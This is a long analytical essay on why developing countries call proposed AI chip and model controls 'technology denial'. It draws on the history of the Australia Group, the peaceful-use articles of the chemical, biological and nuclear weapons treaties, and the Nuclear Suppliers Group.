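# Developing-country resistance to AI controls as technology denial

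## The complaint of technology denial and the controls it is aimed at

Technology denial is the charge that a control presented as a security measure keeps poorer states from technology they need for peaceful purposes. Developing countries have made this charge since the 1970s, first about nuclear equipment and later about chemicals, pathogens and the machines for handling them. Several governments now make it about artificial intelligence, particularly the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

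Suppose attackers use an AI system to help kill a great many people, for example by designing a pathogen or shutting down hospitals and power stations. The United States and its partners that make advanced AI chips or chipmaking machines, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands (the chip-producing coalition), then propose binding controls, meaning restrictions that every state would be legally required to apply. Large chip purchases would need a licence, data centres would have to report their customers, and developers could no longer publish the most capable models. A country that makes no advanced chips has to decide whether to agree. Its own citizens might be the next victims, but it would be promising to police a technology it mostly rents, under rules the owners drafted. The attack is hypothetical, so evidence about how such a country would respond has to come from earlier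 controls on weapons technology and from what governments have said and done about AI restrictions so far.

### Four complaints under one name

The term "technology denial" covers four complaints, and a government can make one without making the others. The UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), which China put forward, contains all four.

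One complaint is that the controls treat states unequally. The Assembly affirmed "the equal rights of all States in terms of peaceful uses", and by that standard a control should treat two buyers who pose the same risk alike. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists an exclusion for qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian company and an American one could therefore build data centres side by side and face different rules. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the American company is less likely to let chips leak to China, which only figures on leakage by type of owner could settle.

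Another complaint is that the states subject to a control did not write it. The Assembly's remedy was "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". This complaint is the easiest to check and usually the hardest to deny, because records show who attended, who saw drafts and whose amendments survived. It also does not depend on the control's results. Even a wise and even-handed control could face this complaint if most of the world was not invited to the meeting that produced it, and giving the excluded states chips would not resolve it.

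Harm to development is much harder to show. Refused licences, delays, higher prices and cancelled projects are evidence of it only when compared with an estimate of what the country would have had without the control. Ereli (2026) argues in *The Compute Hierarchy* that the obstacles in the poorest states are mainly material: unreliable electricity, weak connectivity, few engineers and too little capital. If that is right, lifting every chip restriction would change little in those states, whereas a licence delay for a data centre that already has land and a power connection has a cost that can be calculated. The complaint would then be best founded in middle-income countries with money to spend, even though it draws most of its moral force from the poverty of other countries.

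The last complaint is pretext, the suspicion that security is a cover for commercial or strategic advantage. The Assembly noted with concern that some states try to impose coercive measures through non-proliferation arrangements. Official statements of motive do little to settle whether the suspicion is right. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which in a single sentence commits the United States both to spreading American technology worldwide and to keeping sensitive technology from those who would threaten its security. A government can sincerely want both, so better evidence is whether officials relax a control in return for money, exempt their own firms without a security reason, or keep a restriction after the danger has passed. Ereli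 describes Gulf deals of May 2025 in which Washington bundled chip access with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. These deals are some evidence of pretext, because an investment pledge does not make a dangerous chip safer, though a government that has tied itself to Washington may also guard the chips more carefully.

In the resolution, the Assembly also affirmed that states should not abuse the right to peaceful uses for proliferation, a point the resolution's supporters mention less often. The Assembly therefore accepted, even in the official text of the complaint, that some controls are legitimate. The treaties named in the resolution deal with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the resolution does not mention AI.

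### Who is bound, and by whose consent

Controls on technology come in three legal forms. They differ in whose agreement they need.

A national export control is a domestic rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge may go abroad. One example is the November 2026 chip rule, which the US government imposes on sellers and on anyone who ships the chips onward. The Malaysian government does not sign the rule, vote on it or take on any duty under it, so it has no agreement to refuse, but it can protest, bargain or buy elsewhere.

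In a supplier group, exporting states agree informally on common lists and licensing rules, and each then writes them into its own law. The Australia Group does this for chemical and biological goods. Its members have consented to the rules, but as a political commitment rather than a legal one. A buyer outside the group has not consented to the rules and is not bound by them, but it now faces the same list in some forty countries when it might otherwise have faced it in only one.

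Only a universal duty legally binds the outsider itself. A treaty such as the Chemical Weapons Convention does this with consent in the ordinary sense, because a state can argue over the text, decline to ratify, or later withdraw. The UN Security Council can impose a universal duty more quickly. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors, partly through national export controls. Lawyers call general and lasting duties of this kind Council legislation. Fifteen governments voted on the resolution. The others had consented only by joining the UN, since Article 25 of its Charter commits members to carry out the Council's decisions.

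The difference matters in practice because each state bound by a universal duty has to implement it by drafting a law, staffing a licensing office and inspecting data centres. An American export control more or less works whether or not Malaysia likes it. Malaysia would also be bound by a Council decision it resented, but it might pass a statute and do very little else to implement the decision.

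### Chips, hosted models and open weights

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, treats compute as essential to developing, training and deploying AI systems. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

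Very few firms make the hardware. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents, Nvidia accounted for over 60% of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricated almost every leading AI chip. TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, which has no competitor at the leading edge. High-bandwidth memory, one of the scarce components that Epoch AI tracks, comes mostly from South Korea. A handful of licensing offices can therefore cover nearly the whole supply, which is why governments that want to control AI begin with chips.

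Use is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The remaining 18% or so is in all other countries, including rich ones. Epoch AI separately estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The two figures are similar by coincidence. The first measures where the chips are and the second who owns them, so a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia counts only towards the second.

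Delay puts buyers at a disadvantage in such a market. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. A buyer who waits a year for a licence therefore receives the same machines, but they make up a much smaller share of the computing power being installed worldwide.

Most people who use AI never own an AI chip. They send requests to a model on a company's servers, and the company can refuse a user, a country or a type of request. This is the most common form of model access. A firm that wants to run its own model can instead rent chips in a distant data centre. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips differ from missiles because people can use them remotely from anywhere. Controls on shipments alone don't prevent this remote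 use, which the US government tried to restrict with the November 2026 rule.

Open-weight models are harder to control because the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Chip controls still limit use to some extent, because serving a large model to millions of people takes a lot of hardware, but a control on the model itself has to bind the developer before release. Many of those developers are Chinese. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls China the most prolific contributor to open-source development. A downloaded model is about as close as a country without chip factories can come to owning advanced AI, so a ban on publication would be a loss even to governments that have never applied for a chip licence.

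### The states outside the coalition

Two groups speak for most developing countries at the UN. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961, coordinates its members' positions on disarmament and in UN bodies. It represents 120 developing countries, according to New Vision's *NAM warns world slipping into deeper danger* (2026), and its chair, Uganda since January 2024, delivers the common statement. The Group of 77, founded in 1964 and now with more than 130 members, does similar work on trade, finance and development, often as the "Group of 77 and China". A joint statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites the Group's 2025 declaration against coercive economic measures. The statement complains that such measures, together with over-compliance (firms avoiding risk by refusing even lawful sales), have cut countries off from investment and technology.

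Countries agree less than these common positions suggest. When the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) first came to a vote, 78 states voted in favour, 53 voted against and 32 abstained. Even if all 78 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, some forty members did not support a text that stated the Movement's own grievance. On 25 November 2026, a committee approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance over American and European objections. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), so a similar number of Movement members must have withheld their support even if all 79 votes in favour came from the Movement.

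The members want different things because their circumstances differ. India has a $1.25 billion national compute programme, according to Ereli. It also has a disputed border with China and belongs to the Quad, a security forum with the United States, Japan and Australia. India is not among the five countries that Washington singled out in November 2026, but Brazil is, as the only one outside South-East Asia. Brazil belongs to the Group of 77 but is only an observer in the Non-Aligned Movement, and China is its largest trading partner. When President Lula announced a $4 billion public investment in supercomputing in 2024, he complained of relying on AI from China as well as from the United States, South Korea and Japan. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* quotes him as asking, "Why can't we have our own".

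Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have cheap energy and capital, which most of the others lack, and Ereli counts Gulf states among the world's largest single buyers of AI infrastructure. The United States has required licenses for chip exports to them since 2023. They trade heavily with China but have bargained with Washington for chips, so they have much to lose from a quarrel with the coalition and perhaps something to gain from a regime that shuts out competitors.

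Malaysia is more exposed. It has become one of the main places where foreign companies build data centres, but hosting them gives it little power. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record separately which ones a country's firms supply and which take place on its soil. They stress that neither establishes government control. Malaysia also sits on a suspected smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads the gap as a sign of diverted chips. Trade statistics like these cannot prove smuggling, but they help explain why Washington wants licences there and why, in November 2026, the Malaysian government was considering a law to oversee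 data centres and chip use, as 박 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

For low-income African states, chip licensing is a remote concern. Ereli cites UN figures that put AI use in many low-income countries near 5% of the population, compared with two thirds or more in rich ones. Chinese firms built much of Africa's telephone and data network, and the Chinese company Transsion has sold about 40% of the continent's smartphones. The Atlantic Council's researchers found policymakers in developing countries who called partnership with China unavoidable because they had no other offers. A ministry in that position has little to lose directly from a limit on large chip purchases, and may care much more about who pays for the inspectors.

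### China as target and supplier

China is the main target of the American chip controls, which date from October 2022, and the obvious alternative supplier for states that dislike them. The Atlantic Council counts more than 750 communications projects, worth over $70 billion, that China financed in 122 countries between 2000 and 2021. Chinese companies reportedly undercut Western rivals by 30 to 40%. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, adds that low prices attract developing countries to Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

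A government that broke with the coalition today could get networks and good open-weight models from China, but probably not advanced chips in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China itself relies partly on smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

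China is also the complaint's chief sponsor. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2022, its representative objected to "unreasonable restrictions on developing countries' access" to technology, according to the United Nations' summary, *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the Assembly adopted China's resolution for the fourth time. 万 and 曹 (2026), in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that a foreign ministry spokesman linked the vote to AI and to the widening gap between North and South, and accused unnamed states of building a technological "iron curtain". China would benefit most if the restrictions were lifted, which is a reason to read its advocacy carefully but doesn't show that the grievance is invented. As a permanent member of the Security Council, China also has a veto,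 so the Council could legislate an AI control only if China voted for it or abstained.

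## The Australia Group and the treaty promises of peaceful cooperation

A Chinese veto in the Security Council would not stop exporting states from agreeing on AI controls among themselves. Fifteen countries agreed on such controls for chemicals in 1985, when they founded the supplier group now called the Australia Group. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), an Australian commentary in The Strategist, presents the group as a model for dealing with AI-enabled weapons. Developing countries made their most careful legal argument about technology denial against this same group. They could base it on the peaceful-use clause in each of the two weapons treaties the group supports, an article that promises the parties cooperation in the peaceful uses of the technology.

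### Iraq's suppliers

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agent against Iran. Iraq had bought much of what it needed to make them through ordinary trade. According to *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, Iraq made its mustard gas from thiodiglycol, a chemical then widely used in the textile industry. Several governments began to require export licences in April 1984, but their lists of controlled chemicals differed and buyers exploited the gaps. Australia proposed harmonising the lists, and the first meeting took place in Brussels in June 1985, as Romania's National Agency for Export Controls recounts in *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005). In the early 1990s the members extended the controls to pathogens and biological equipment.

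Iran suffered thousands of casualties in the Iraqi attacks, but it became one of the Group's most persistent critics and did not accept the controls, which suppliers were applying to Iran as well as to Iraq. Iran was also one of the Group's suspects. In the chair's statement from its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group (2026) still named Iran, alongside Russia and North Korea, among the countries whose chemical and biological activities worry its members.

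### One sale under the Group's rules

The Australia Group keeps five common control lists, which cover chemical precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons), chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens. The equipment list for chemicals includes reaction vessels of between 100 and 20,000 litres if the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of glass or certain resistant metals. If a drug company in Bangladesh orders a 5,000-litre glass-lined reactor from a German manufacturer, the manufacturer therefore needs a licence. It applies to the German government, because the Group itself does not issue licences.

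German officials then assess the risk by asking whether the stated use makes sense for this buyer, whether the buyer has diverted goods before, whether another government has refused it, and how good Bangladesh's own export controls are. Under the Group's guidelines, they should refuse if they judge that the reactor is meant for a weapons programme or that "a significant risk of diversion exists".

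If Germany refuses, it notifies the other members. If a Japanese firm then wants to sell essentially the same reactor to the same company, Japan must consult Germany before granting a licence, though it can still grant one afterwards. This no-undercut rule stops a refused buyer from shopping around and reassures German manufacturers that their competitors will not simply pick up the order.

A smaller, 90-litre reactor would not be on the list, but the German firm would still need a licence if its government told it that the reactor might be for chemical weapons. If the firm already knew this, it would have to tell the government. Members call these provisions catch-all controls, and the no-undercut rule does not cover refusals made under them.

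The guidelines give the Bangladeshi company no right to a hearing, an explanation or an appeal. Each decision "remains the sole and sovereign judgment of the Government" that makes it. Governments may also speed up licences for destinations whose records they consider excellent, so how long an honest buyer waits can depend on where it is.

The Group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union, and it decides by consensus. Its precursor list had 63 chemicals in 2005. By February 2020 it had 64, about 25 of which were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's own lists, called schedules, according to the slide presentation *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020). Sodium cyanide, which gold mines use in bulk, is one of the unscheduled chemicals. The members have since revised the lists, most recently in 2026.

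The same presentation describes the refusal rate in most countries as "very low" but gives no number. Members exchange their refusals in confidence, so a government outside the Group cannot check the claim. Even a published rate would leave out the firms that never applied and the orders that buyers cancelled while they waited. Some refusals, however, stopped purchases for weapons programmes, and those should not count as harm to development. The members have long maintained that their controls affect sales to only a few countries. That may well be true, but they are asking the affected countries to accept it without being able to check.

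### The argument from Articles X and XI

The Non-Aligned Movement's case against the Australia Group starts with promises in the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. In Article X of the biological treaty, the parties promise to help bring about "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and every party has a right to take part in it. Article XI of the chemical treaty makes a similar promise for chemicals. It also forbids the parties to maintain restrictions on peaceful trade among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". Many developing countries regard these articles as what they were promised in return for giving up the weapons and, under the chemical treaty, opening their factories to inspectors.

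The next premise is that a party is in good standing unless the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has found it in breach, and that a club of exporters has no authority to treat it as a suspect. The treaties give all parties the same rights, and the chemical treaty has its own body, the OPCW, to verify compliance. In a joint statement with China, the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) called the OPCW "the competent international organization" for that task. The treaty's trade rules lend this premise some support, since the harshest of them apply to states outside the treaty. The 1993 editorial *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that exporters had to obtain end-use certificates for many chemicals going to non-parties during the first three years, and after that had to stop trading one whole schedule of chemicals with them.

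The Group restricts trade even with parties in good standing, since its guidelines apply to every destination outside the exporter's jurisdiction and do not exempt parties to the treaties. Together, the three premises imply that the restriction breaks the promise. At a meeting on the biological treaty, the Non-Aligned Movement (2019) declared that "unjustified restrictions" on dual-use technology for purposes such as disease control "should be considered a violation of Article X".

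The members reply by citing other articles of the same treaties. Article III of the biological treaty forbids a party to transfer weapons materials "to any recipient whatsoever", or "in any way to assist" a state in acquiring them. Article I of the chemical treaty similarly bans assistance. A government cannot keep that promise without knowing what its companies ship, and it finds out by requiring licences. In 1994 the members stated that neglecting this duty would amount to "tacit support for manufacture of weapons of mass destruction".

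On whether exports should be licensed at all, the Australia Group's members have the stronger argument. The treaty's ban on weapons-related transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" includes transfers to fellow parties. Since Article X promises exchange only for peaceful purposes, someone has to judge the purpose before the goods are shipped.

Syria's record also weakens the premise about good standing, because a supplier that trusted Syria's formal standing would have been relying on a false declaration. In their 2022 statement, the non-aligned parties and China welcomed reports that Syria had finished destroying all its declared chemical weapons. In May 2026, the head of the OPCW reported a significant discovery of munitions and chemicals that the former Syrian regime had never declared.

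But the members' reply justifies only part of their practice. A duty not to assist weapons programmes explains why Germany licenses reactors, but not why 42 governments write the lists in private for everyone else, or why a refused buyer need not be told the reason. Members have good reason to coordinate, because separate national lists left gaps in 1984. They also have good reason to keep individual refusals secret where the evidence comes from intelligence. Neither reason justifies denying an honest buyer any way to contest a mistake.

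The Movement objects to "unjustified" restrictions. Hardly anyone could deny that such restrictions violate Article X, so the disagreement is over who decides which restrictions are unjustified. An official who refuses the Bangladeshi order on solid intelligence is honouring Article III, but a refusal made because the file contains little information and refusing is safer is hard to reconcile with Article X. The two refusals look identical from Dhaka, and no body under the biological treaty can tell them apart. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each party interprets for itself what the article covers and what counts as complying with it.

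### The pledge of 1992

During the last months of negotiation on the chemical treaty, non-aligned states argued that Article XI would make barriers to the chemical trade inadmissible. The Group's members needed those states to sign. On 6 August 1992, at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the treaty, the members pledged to review their export restrictions "with the aim of removing such measures for the benefit of States Parties" that were fully complying with the treaty.

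Within months, the British minister Douglas Hogg described the pledge more cautiously. He told Parliament that the Group had undertaken to review its work to ensure consistency with the treaty, and that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls, according to Hansard (1992). The members reaffirmed the pledge in 1994 and 1995, but in the same statements they described their licensing as already consistent with Article XI because it was aimed only at weapons programmes. If so, the review had no measures to remove. By 1998 the members were pledging to keep their licensing policies under review to ensure they remained consistent with the treaty, and this commitment no longer mentioned the aim of removing the measures.

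The members did not break the pledge as written. It covered only parties "acting in full compliance", and the members had never given anyone else the job of judging compliance. Still, a government that ratified the treaty expecting the controls to fade away had reason to feel cheated. The precursor list was no shorter in 2020 than in 2005. The 1993 editorial had described the Group as a stop-gap, to be replaced by the treaty's own verification once there was enough confidence in it. It had also warned that the Group would look discriminatory even to states that kept every rule, because its 25 members included no African country and only one each from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America.

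If an AI regime came with an offer to relax its controls later, diplomats from the countries that heard the 1992 pledge would probably ask for a date, and for a body other than the suppliers to decide whether the conditions had been met.

### Transfers in the protocol talks

The biological treaty has no inspectors. In 1994 its parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to strengthen it, and from 1995 to 2001 that group negotiated a protocol that would have provided for declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. Non-aligned delegations tied the inspections to trade, and several wanted the protocol to replace the Australia Group's transfer rules with agreed ones and let states challenge refusals. Australia Group members would not give a say over their licences to an international body that might include states they suspected. In *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), export-control researcher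 Kolja Brockmann calls the Australia Group a major point of contention in the talks.

In the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, put forward a compromise text that offered programmes of cooperation and left licensing decisions with national governments. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and told the other delegations that redrafting would not help. The United States objected mainly that the inspections would miss cheats and expose biodefence work and company secrets, but American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended them. Less than three years earlier, the United States had agreed with the rest of the Australia Group that a binding protocol "should be concluded as a matter of priority".

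The fight over transfers therefore contributed to the failure but was not its main cause. It took up years of negotiating time and gave Washington another reason to refuse. It also left some non-aligned governments, including Iran's, dissatisfied with Tóth's text. It is impossible to know whether they would have blocked the text if the United States had accepted it, because they never had to choose. The Movement has called for the negotiations to resume ever since, and in 2019 it urged "the party rejecting negotiations to reconsider its policy". Most of its members probably want inspections under a treaty that binds everyone equally, but they also risk very little by calling for a protocol while they can rely on the United States to refuse one.

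The attacks of 11 September 2001 came seven weeks after Mahley's speech. In June 2002 the Australia Group adopted tougher controls, directed partly at terrorists, according to a press release reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Brockmann finds that the attacks helped more people recognise that export controls can keep such weapons from terrorists, and made it possible for the Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540. The atmosphere became more cooperative in the early 2000s, and many governments that had no export controls went on to write some. Most of them borrowed the Group's lists, directly or through the European Union's version. The shock of the attacks moved governments towards control, even though no chemical or biological weapon was involved, but the parties still return to the old argument whenever they discuss Article X.

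### What is on offer in 2026

In 2022 the parties to the biological treaty agreed to try again and set up a Working Group to recommend, among other things, a mechanism for cooperation under Article X. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chairman circulated that October, lists cooperation measures including a network of laboratories, teaching materials, fellowships, advice on national strategies, and a better database for matching offers of help with requests. The draft repeats the treaty's phrase "fullest possible exchange" in describing the laboratory network. Its Article X measures include no procedure for a buyer whose licence a supplier has refused.

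The emphasis has moved from trade to assistance. The non-aligned parties had asked for a mechanism to secure compliance with Article X, which implies that a party could be found in breach of it. The mechanism under discussion would instead "facilitate and support" cooperation. In June 2026 the Australia Group's members encouraged progress on it, at little risk to themselves, because paying for fellowships does not limit their discretion over licences.

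Assistance can also shrink after a treaty is signed. In 2022, the non-aligned parties and China complained that the OPCW had moved more than €2 million out of its cooperation programme since 2015. The sum is modest for an international organisation, but the programme is one of the few ways Article XI leads to actual funding.

Even the modest version has been slow to arrive. The Working Group decides by consensus and was supposed to finish, preferably before the end of 2025. Its February 2026 session made limited progress, CBW Events reported in *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the August session adopted only a brief procedural report and that the draft had reached its seventh revision by the end of that month. The Working Group met again in Geneva in December for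 what was due to be its last session. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned delegates on 7 December that AI could dramatically increase the biological threat, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. By then, the parties had been discussing the mechanism for more than three years without agreeing on it.

### Why India and Mexico went in

While the treaty talks dragged on, two countries from the other side of the argument joined the Australia Group, Mexico in 2013 and India, its newest member, in 2018. Both had sat in the Group of 21, the caucus of mostly non-aligned states at the Conference on Disarmament, and India had been one of the Australia Group's sharper critics.

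The dates when countries joined are better established than their motives. India's entry was part of a campaign that began in earnest in 2010, when the United States announced its support for Indian membership of all four main supplier groups. India joined the missile group in 2016 and the conventional-arms group in 2017. It most wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China blocked its entry, and each of the other memberships strengthened its claim to be a responsible supplier. Mexico joined three of the four groups within about two years, apparently to become a trusted place for advanced manufacturing. Brockmann cites research suggesting that states gain economically from adopting full export controls, because suppliers worry less about where their goods will end up.

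Membership gave India a veto over every future change to the lists, because the Group decides by consensus. India could also see other members' export refusals and risk assessments, and question their licensing decisions as a fellow member. To qualify, an applicant must already require export licences for everything on the common lists and be willing to punish violations. India accepted these conditions, so its earlier objection cannot have been to export controls as such.

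India's interests had also changed, so its complaint may not have been about exclusion all along. By 2018 it had a large chemical industry and exported goods that other countries might want to control. A country that moves from buying to selling may change its mind about licences because it now has something to protect. India has not fully changed sides. It abstained on China's General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024, when most of the Group's members voted against them.

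In 2015 Kazakhstan formally declared that it would follow the Group's guidelines and lists, a status known as adherence, which brings briefings and assistance but no vote. It then voted for all three of those resolutions. The Kazakh government evidently saw no contradiction between applying the controls at home and objecting to how a few states run them. Kazakhstan was the only adherent until Albania and Montenegro did the same in 2025. Brockmann suggests that adherence puts other governments off because it looks like second-class membership. Singapore and the Philippines, for instance, have advanced control systems that include the Group's lists, but neither had declared adherence when he wrote in 2025.

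Many of the remaining critics cannot join the Group as India did. It admits only countries that make, export or tranship the listed goods, so a country that merely buys them cannot join however good its laws are. The rule is sensible for a body that coordinates exporters. Under the same rule, a similar group for AI chips could admit India, and perhaps Malaysia as a transit country, but not a state that only rents computing time.

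## Nuclear supplier restrictions and the right to peaceful nuclear energy

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the export-control group India most wanted to join, was formed in response to India's first nuclear test. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporting governments started meeting in London the next year, and their rules kept India out of most nuclear trade until 2008. Developing countries can cite a stronger text against nuclear suppliers than Article X of the biological weapons treaty or Article XI of the chemical weapons treaty, because the nuclear treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

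### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and has 191 parties, according to Pandey (2026) in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* Article IX (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. In Article VI, these five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but without a deadline. All the other parties renounced nuclear weapons in Article II and accepted inspections (known as safeguards) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Article III.

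Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". The parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, a phrase that the drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention later borrowed. Under Article III, inspections must not hamper a party's economic or technological development. Pandey counts civilian nuclear cooperation and the prospect that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states would eventually disarm as the two rewards for giving up nuclear weapons.

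The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is itself unequal. The chemical and biological weapons treaties ban those weapons for everyone, so critics of the Australia Group have to look for unequal treatment in what exporters do. India refused to sign the NPT largely because of its inequality. Under the treaty's 1967 cut-off, India could have joined only as a state without nuclear weapons, while China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, kept its bombs. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a term that was less unusual then than it is now. Article V of the NPT provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions, at low cost, with states that have no nuclear weapons.

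### How suppliers narrowed the promise

In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) reconstructs the suppliers' response from British government archives. Canada had agreed to provide the reactor before the IAEA existed, and had not required inspections of it. By 1974 a committee of exporters kept a list of equipment whose sale should trigger inspections, but it had tied its work to the NPT, which France had not signed. The United States therefore invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union to separate talks.

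The suppliers' group had grown to fifteen governments by February 1978, when the IAEA published the group's guidelines. A buyer without nuclear weapons now had to promise not to use its imports for any nuclear explosion, accept inspections of them, protect them against theft and observe limits on passing them on. It could not enrich uranium above 20% in an imported plant without the supplier's consent. Members also agreed to exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which can produce bomb material as well as reactor fuel.

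None of this applied to sales to the five weapon states. One of British officials' three aims in the 1975 talks was to protect Britain's status as a weapon state. When the members drew up rules for dual-use goods in the early 1990s, the Ministry of Defence worried that the rules might make it harder to buy equipment for Britain's own weapons programme.

No developing country helped write the guidelines. In November 1975 the members discussed admitting "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not reach a decision. They left out Australia because inviting one uranium exporter would have meant inviting others, such as South Africa, Niger and Gabon.

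The members also failed to agree on full-scope safeguards, which would require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. Without this requirement, a country could run an imported reactor under inspection while making bomb material in an uninspected plant it had built itself. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted the requirement, but France refused to tie its exports to a treaty it considered discriminatory. France then resisted further meetings, arguing that developing countries would think the suppliers were uniting against them. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

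Stewart attributes the long gap mainly to the French position on safeguards and to President Carter's preoccupation with reprocessing. France may have used the developing countries' complaint as a convenient excuse, but Britain also took it seriously. When Britain wanted controls on enrichment components in 1981, it went to the older NPT committee, partly because the Group of 77 was less likely to attack that body as a club of nuclear haves.

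The suppliers began meeting again because of Iraq, where inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme after the Gulf War of 1991, even though the country had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. At Warsaw in April 1992, the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. It also adopted a control list for dual-use goods, and its members began to notify one another when they refused an export.

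Most developing countries lost nothing under the new condition because, as NPT parties, they already had to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. It mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined the treaty. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history, the NPT's parties endorsed the policy at their 1995 conference, which means that far more states have agreed to the rule than helped write it.

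The limits that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in June 2011 are harder to reconcile with Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A member should now sell enrichment or reprocessing technology only to an NPT party that complies fully with its safeguards and has brought into force the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The NPT does not require the protocol, so a state can meet all its treaty obligations and still be ineligible to buy this technology. Argentina and Brazil, which had not accepted the protocol, won an alternative based on their regional inspection system. Sellers should also try to supply enrichment plants in a form that the buyer cannot copy.

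### The objection at the review conferences

Non-aligned parties to the NPT use its review conferences, held about every five years, to object to supplier restrictions. In its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the Non-Aligned Movement complained of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, "including through non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". It claimed that every state has a sovereign right to a full national fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. The Movement also wanted decisions on any multilateral alternative to national fuel plants to be made by consensus.

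Indonesia made the legal argument in another committee the same day, in a second *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). It argued that inspections under Article III provide the assurance that makes trade under Article IV possible. On this reading, a state that has opened all its facilities to the IAEA has met the condition for trade, and exporters who ask for more are acting against "the letter and spirit of the Treaty".

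The same governments want stricter treatment of countries outside the NPT. They demanded that these countries accept full-scope safeguards and join the treaty before receiving any nuclear cooperation. India, the best-known victim of nuclear denial, belongs to the Movement but not to the NPT. It therefore takes no part in these statements, and the demand would exclude it from nuclear cooperation.

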